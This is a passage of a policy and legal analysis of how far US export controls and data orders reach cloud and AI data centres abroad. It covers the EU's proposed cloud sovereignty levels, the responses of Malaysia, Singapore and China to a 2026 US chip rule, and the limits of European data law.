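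A locally owned operator is a stronger protection, but only if its business is local too. In 2025 an Ontario judge upheld a police order for the French company OVHcloud to hand over data that it stored in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud argued that French law forbade it to comply, but it had a Canadian subsidiary, and the order did not depend on the company's nationality.

Encryption protects data from whoever runs the machines. Microsoft, for instance, lets some customers keep their keys outside its cloud and withdraw access at any time. This works well for stored files, but chips normally need unencrypted data for AI training or inference, so the customer would also need confidential computing. The keys don't help if the operator closes the customer's account, because the customer would have no machines on which to use its encrypted files.

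A data embassy is meant to protect data from the host state, not from the operator's home state. In 2017 Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of important government databases in a Luxembourg data centre, under protections like those of an embassy. Luxembourg's police may not enter that part of the building without Estonia's consent. Estonia owns the servers, and a company owned by the Luxembourg state houses them. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would let foreign governments, and in some cases companies, keep data in the kingdom under foreign law. If an American cloud company ran a data embassy, the US government could still send the company an order.

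| Arrangement | Home state orders the operator to hand over data | Home state orders the operator to refuse or cut off a customer |
|---|---|---|
| American company runs the cloud, with data kept locally | Still effective | Still effective |
| Local partner runs it on American software | Largely ineffective if only the partner has logins and keys | The supplier can withhold software, but cannot log the customer out |
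| Local company owns and runs it | No claim through nationality, though business abroad may create another | No claim through nationality |
| Customer holds the encryption keys | Produces only unreadable files, unless the data is in use | Still effective |
| Data embassy | Depends on who runs the machines | Depends on who runs the machines |

None of these arrangements ends the American claim over the chips. A local owner may even be worse off, because the November rule makes it easier for American-owned operators in Malaysia to import the chips.

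### Europe's proposed levels of sovereignty

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would control how public bodies buy cloud services. The proposal notes that three foreign companies have over 70% of the European cloud market. The European Commission gives two reasons for concern: foreign laws that mandate access to data, and the risk that a decision abroad could interrupt a service. Public bodies would assess how sensitive their work is and choose providers at one of four levels. Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* summarises them:

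- Level 1: the provider stores and processes the data in the EU.
- Level 2: the provider shows that it is independent of foreign countries and discloses where its software comes from.
- Level 3: Europeans own and control the provider, and its staff meet citizenship rules. The Commission may accept providers from selected other countries.
- Level 4: the provider controls its entire software supply chain, and no foreign country can interfere.

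American companies already meet the first level. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, said the CLOUD Act made the stricter requirements "difficult to reach". Level 4 has no exception for friendly countries. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a provider would also have to show that nobody in a foreign country has effective control over the design or maintenance of its software.

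The proposal's effect depends on how many contracts would need the higher levels. The Commission estimates that only 1% of public services need level 4, though level 3 could cover many more. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* finds that American companies are not explicitly barred, that only 15 of 120 points in a tender would be reserved for favouring European providers, and that a public body could keep its American supplier if the alternatives cost disproportionately more. Irion and Zuzanna Warso's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) similarly argues that the proposal treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security problem and will probably preserve the status quo.

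American industry objects for the opposite reason. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calls the act discriminatory and warns that it could severely fragment the market (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). The German digital association Bitkom supports the proposal but wants it to stay open to trusted partners from elsewhere. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) finds that the split is largely between European and foreign interests. The discrimination complaint has some merit, since levels 3 and 4 depend on who owns a company and not on what it has done. But the risk that worries the Commission also comes from ownership, because the CLOUD Act and American sanctions bind American companies however careful they are.

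The law would mainly apply to public bodies, although the Commission could later require private companies in some sectors to assess the same risks. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, and supporters hope for adoption in late 2027. Even if adopted in full, it would do little for a private AI developer in Europe whose American cloud company received an order to stop serving the developer.

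### Malaysia follows the American rule

On 18 November 2026, the day before the American rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centre operators should comply with it. He told Reuters that the chips were strategic assets and that the rule would give investors "clear direction", according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. The government was asking American officials about licensing and services to third parties, and planned to notify all approved projects once they had explained the requirements. The Straits Times later reported that Johari told operators to treat the rule as already in force, although his ministry had issued no official notice.

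Six days later, after the United States had blacklisted Megaspeed and its associates, the ministry went further and urged operators to stop dealing with the listed firms. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) calls the notice an advisory. Malaysian law did not cancel existing contracts with the firms, so an operator would need a clause that let it leave, such as a promise by the customer to obey export controls. If the operator ended a lease without such a clause, the tenant might sue in a Malaysian court and win damages, even though both governments wanted it gone.

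Malaysia has not always been so accommodating. In May 2024, when American officials came to discuss funding for Iran and its allies, the home minister said that Malaysia recognised only sanctions imposed by the United Nations Security Council. One difference in 2026 was that Malaysia could not replace the chips at stake. Another was that the United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of the year, with about RM60 billion against about RM38 billion from China, according to The Straits Times. The government also avoided endorsing the American accusations. Johari said he had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips, and that "we cannot simply accuse".

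The Malaysian government's support makes the American rule far easier to enforce, because it removes the objection that the United States is giving orders in another country. But Malaysia offered that support as advice and could withdraw it just as easily.

### Singapore, China and a threat from Trump

Singapore was more guarded. Two ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to American officials about "trusted access" for Singapore companies. They also said they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, including export controls, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Like Malaysia, Singapore did not dispute Washington's right to make the rule.

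Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and later asked the United States for assistance. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, complained that the American server maker Supermicro had given investigators very little information, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. A host state can inspect buildings and company registers but may need records from the chip seller's country, just as the United States needs records from the host.

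On 17 November China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but neither ministry named any. If China issued a blocking order like the one for the refiners, operators in Southeast Asia with large Chinese customers would have to choose between complying with the United States and complying with China, whatever their own governments advised.

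Washington may also reduce the number of operators it can work through. On 20 November President Trump said that American companies building data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax", because China would otherwise "take all of them". He gave no details and said he had not yet told his own officials, according to *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026). *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said a planned data centre in Finland would not go ahead. A week later it was still unclear how the remarks might become policy, according to *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026).

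Such a tax would be well grounded in international law, because a state may tax its own companies and Finland has no legal right to an American company's investment. But it would work against the American interest in having American operators abroad, since local or Chinese companies might build the sites instead. European customers who must keep data in the EU could not switch to data centres in Virginia, so many would look for a European provider.

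### From data to computing

Data laws give a host state only partial protection against orders about computing. They are most useful against orders to check customers. If an American parent told its Frankfurt subsidiary to report to Washington who owns its customers, the owners' names and birth dates would be personal data, and the subsidiary would need a legal ground under European law to send them. A duty under American law would not be enough by itself. The subsidiary could probably collect the same details more easily for its own screening, since companies may process some personal data for their own legitimate interests.

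An order to refuse a customer does not involve transferring data, so Article 48 and Article 32 would not apply. The 1996 blocking law covers only the American laws on its list, which concern Cuba and Iran, so the EU would have to add the AI chip rules before a refused developer could use it. Until then, a customer that had not yet signed a contract would have little to sue over, because companies may generally choose their customers unless they break rules on discrimination or competition.

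A shut-off raises more legal questions, because the customer has a contract and perhaps work in progress. Courts can act quickly, as Nayara's suit suggests. But a judge in Frankfurt who ordered the subsidiary to restore an account might find that only staff in the United States could do it. Seizing the building would not help much without the operator's software. A host state that wants to be able to keep the machines running has to arrange it beforehand. Norway did this by giving its regulator the power to make operators use staff and technology located in the country during a crisis.

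The home state's procedures for data warrants and export licences also differ. A company that receives a data warrant can ask an American judge to consider foreign law, but one that needs an export licence applies to BIS, which has no duty to weigh the host state's law in the same way. The customer whose service is at stake may have no hearing. Two governments could improve on this with an agreement modelled on the CLOUD Act's executive agreements, setting out which customers operators must check, who receives the reports and how a refused customer can appeal. The United States would find it easiest to reach such an agreement with countries that already share its concerns about China.

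The host's willingness to resist probably depends most on who the customer is. In the data disputes, the US government wanted files that European governments thought they had a duty to protect. In Malaysia, it wanted operators to turn away Chinese companies, which cost Malaysia some business but deprived few Malaysians of anything. The French government would have a stronger reason to fight an order to cut off a French AI developer from a data centre near Paris.
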